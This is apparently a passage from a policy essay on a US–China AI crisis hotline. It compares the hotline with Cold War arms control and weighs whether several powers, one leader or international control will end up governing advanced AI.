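The Cold War partly supports each camp. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and within two months signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after nine more years of building them. If AI capabilities keep doubling every few months, limits agreed after a similar delay would come far too late to prevent superintelligence.

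The sceptics have the better case so far, mainly because the two governments have published so little about how the channel will work. The governments could strengthen the other side's case with little effort by naming the officials who will answer an alert, agreeing on examples of incidents to report and rehearsing one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

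If governments and developers continue as they are, several powers will probably have advanced AI. The United States is trying to keep its lead, but its controls have not stopped Chinese developers from following within months, and China is building its own chip industry and finding partners abroad. The United States could still gain a lasting lead if AI progress starts to reinforce itself faster than rivals can copy it. International control is the least likely result of current policies, because neither government has publicly offered to stop at any particular level of capability.
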